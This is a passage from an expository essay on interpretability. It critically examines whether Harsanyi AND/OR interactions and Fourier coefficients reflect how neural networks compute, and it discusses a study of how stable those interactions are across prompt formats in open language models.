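Ren and colleagues treat functions like the last two as exceptions to their theorem. Their example of an OR function is a network that recognises the sky from any one of many blue patches, and they suggest treating this as a single concept and removing it before computing the rest. They set aside the odd-number function because it isn't typical of classification and has "no inference patterns". But the odd-number function follows a very simple rule, which a single Fourier coefficient expresses.

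In less extreme cases, two sparse descriptions can still differ on what matters. For "not very good", the three strongest Harsanyi interactions are those of "not" with "good", "good" alone, and "very" with "good". Keeping only these gives an R² of 0.87. The three largest Fourier coefficients are those of "not" alone, "not" with "good", and "good" alone, and keeping only these gives 0.955. "Not" alone has the largest Fourier coefficient, but its Harsanyi interaction is only a fifth as strong as the strongest one.

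The two are consistent because the Harsanyi interaction of "not" is its effect with everything else masked, while the Fourier coefficient reflects its average effect over all contexts. Kang and colleagues use Fourier coefficients mainly for calculation, because their earlier algorithm, which searched for Harsanyi interactions directly, was too sensitive to noise. They note that the resulting surrogate is easy to convert into AND interactions.

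AND interactions may still be the best choice for explaining a phrase like "green hand", because people understand them easily, but this doesn't show that the network uses them.

### Does the network compute these interactions?

Interactions depend only on a network's outputs, so two networks with the same outputs have the same interactions even if they work differently inside. Exclusive-or is a simple example. Two ReLU units can compute it with the earlier formula,

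ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

or as

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Both networks have Harsanyi interactions of 1 for each feature and −2 for the pair. In the first network, the −2 corresponds to a unit with a weight of −2 that is active only when both features are present. In the second network, no unit corresponds to the −2, because both units are zero when both features are present.

A network can be built to guarantee the match. *HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) uses hidden units that are zero unless every input feature they depend on is present. Each unit computes a weighted sum of earlier units, and an AND step sets the result to zero if any of those earlier units is zero. The network's output is a weighted sum of all the units, so the Harsanyi interaction of a group of features is the weighted total of the units that depend on exactly that group. Running the network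 once gives these interactions and the exact Shapley values. Two units for the same group can still cancel, leaving an interaction of zero although both are active.

Ordinary networks don't have this structure, so researchers need to test whether interactions are linked to internal parts. They could look for units whose removal eliminates a particular interaction but leaves the others mostly unchanged.

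Zhang's group has partly answered this objection. Ren and colleagues explicitly set aside cognitive questions and ask only whether a small set of patterns can explain how masking changes the output. They, like Li and Zhang, say that it is still hard to call interactions the ultimate or essential explanation of a network. The claim that a small set of patterns explains the effects of masking is much easier to defend than the claim that interactions are the network's internal logic.

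### What happens when the prompt format changes?

If interactions are a model's inference patterns, they should change little when only the prompt's punctuation or capitalization changes. Qin and colleagues tested this on 50 open language models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and InternLM families, with up to 72 billion parameters. Their 2026 ICML conference paper comes from Tongji University rather than from Zhang's group, but its corresponding author, Wen Shen, also co-wrote the sparsity theorem.

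The researchers used multiple-choice questions from two standard collections, ARC and MMLU. They wrote each question in five formats that differed only in details such as "Answers:" or "ANSWERS:", one colon or two, and "A." or "A)". The features were the words of the question and the answer options, and the format stayed fixed during masking. The value function was the log-odds of the correct answer.

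Qin and colleagues first checked whether a small share of the AND and OR interactions could reproduce the network's outputs. In their plots, the strongest 3% or 5% closely match the outputs on all masked inputs, and they describe the error as minimal. However, they fitted the interactions to these same outputs, so they didn't test them on new masks, as was done for SPEX. Even 3% to 5% can also be a large number of interactions. One of their questions, "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs?", has nine words and four one-word options. If all 13 are features, there are over 16,000 AND and OR interactions, and 3% to 5% of them is about 490 to 820. That is far fewer than the 8,192 outputs they reproduce, but still too many to be a short list of concepts.

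They then compared the salient interactions between pairs of formats. An interaction counted as stable if it kept its sign and its strength changed by no more than a factor of two. For the question about eggs, the interaction of "lay" and "eggs" was stable, at 0.62 in one format and 0.61 in the other. The interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

In case studies where the model gave the same answer in both formats, 60% to 80% of the salient interactions were unstable. Across all questions where the answer changed, about half of the salient interactions reversed sign, and only 2.7% to 6.8% were stable.

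To compare models, Qin and colleagues took every interaction that was salient in either format, divided the absolute change in its effect by the average of its two absolute values, and averaged the results. The score is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if every interaction reverses its sign or disappears. Scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even 1.27 is high, because an interaction that keeps its sign must change in strength by a factor of about 4.5 to score that much.

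They found four factors that went with lower scores:

- *Fine-tuning on instructions.* Llama-3-8B scored 1.66 before fine-tuning and 1.47 after it.
- *Size.* The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models went from 1.68 with 0.5 billion parameters to 1.27 with 72 billion.
- *Dense architecture.* A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some. The dense Qwen3-32B scored 1.41 and the mixture-of-experts Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 1.58, both after instruction tuning.
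- *Examples in the prompt.* Adding one solved example lowered the score considerably in most models, and further examples had less effect.

The full list of scores includes exceptions. OLMo-7B scored higher than the smaller OLMo-1B (1.70 vs. 1.63), and the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral-8x7B scored lower than the dense Mistral-7B (1.70 vs. 1.75). But the ranking of models hardly depended on the salience threshold, and the four factors had similar effects on open-ended tasks and with paraphrased prompts.

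Interactions among small groups of words were the most stable, and those among large groups were the least stable. Qin and colleagues were surprised that all four factors mainly stabilised the interactions among small groups.

### Unstable reasoning or an unstable measure?

Qin and colleagues conclude that the models' internal patterns are unreliable, even when the models' answers don't change. But the interactions could also change a lot because the method magnifies small differences in the outputs. Either way, these unstable interactions are poor candidates for concepts that a model applies consistently. A defender of the claim that strong interactions are concepts could limit it to small groups of input features, whose interactions are more stable.

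As in a random function, independent changes in the outputs add up in the Harsanyi interactions of large groups, which would explain why these interactions are less stable. The four-word interaction in the question about eggs changed by 0.58. If the effects are in log-odds and we ignore the AND–OR split, random changes of about 0.14 in each of the 16 outputs it combines would be enough to produce that change. Each would move a probability from 50% to 54%, which usually wouldn't change the model's answer.

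The split between AND and OR interactions can make the instability worse. "Not very good" has two equally short splits, and a tiny change in the outputs or a different starting point for the optimiser could determine which one we get. If we switch from one split to the other, the effects of "not", "good", "not AND good" and "not OR good" all change by a factor of at least five or go from zero to a nonzero value, while two others stay the same. Four of the six interactions, or 67%, would therefore count as unstable even though all eight outputs are the same under both splits.

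Two smaller problems affect the scores. Qin and colleagues divided the effects in each format by the strongest one, so if only the strongest doubles, all the others appear to halve. They also ran the models with 16-bit numbers, which round scores between 8 and 16 to steps of about 0.008. Rounding errors of this size hardly affect a four-word interaction, but could change a 13-word one by roughly 0.2.

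Qin and colleagues support the score mainly by showing that models with higher scores also changed their answers more often. Unstable reasoning could explain this, but so could small random changes in the outputs, which would make both the answers and the interactions less stable. An internal measure didn't support their ranking. They compared the vectors that each model's last layer computed for different formats, using cosine similarity, which is higher when two vectors point in more similar directions. The fine-tuned version was more stable in only 7 of 15 pairs of models. Qin and colleagues conclude that the vectors are too coarse a measure. They may be right, but the interaction scores still lack internal confirmation.

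Several tests could separate the two explanations:

- *Repeat the fit.* Fit the AND and OR interactions twice to the same outputs, with different starting points. Any change then comes from the measure.
- *Compare the outputs directly.* If the outputs on all masked inputs are nearly the same in two formats but the interactions differ greatly, the measure is magnifying small differences. If the outputs differ greatly too, the model really does respond differently, at least to masked text.
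- *Use a measure with only one solution.* Pairwise Banzhaf indices don't require a choice between AND and OR, and they average over many contexts instead of adding up errors.
- *Fit both formats together.* If one set of interactions reproduces both sets of outputs almost as well as two separate sets, the instability was avoidable.
- *Change the question.* Masked text may cause instability that never occurs with normal text. If the combination of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" matters in one format but not in the other, replacing "dogs" with another mammal or removing "NOT" should affect the model's answers differently in the two formats.
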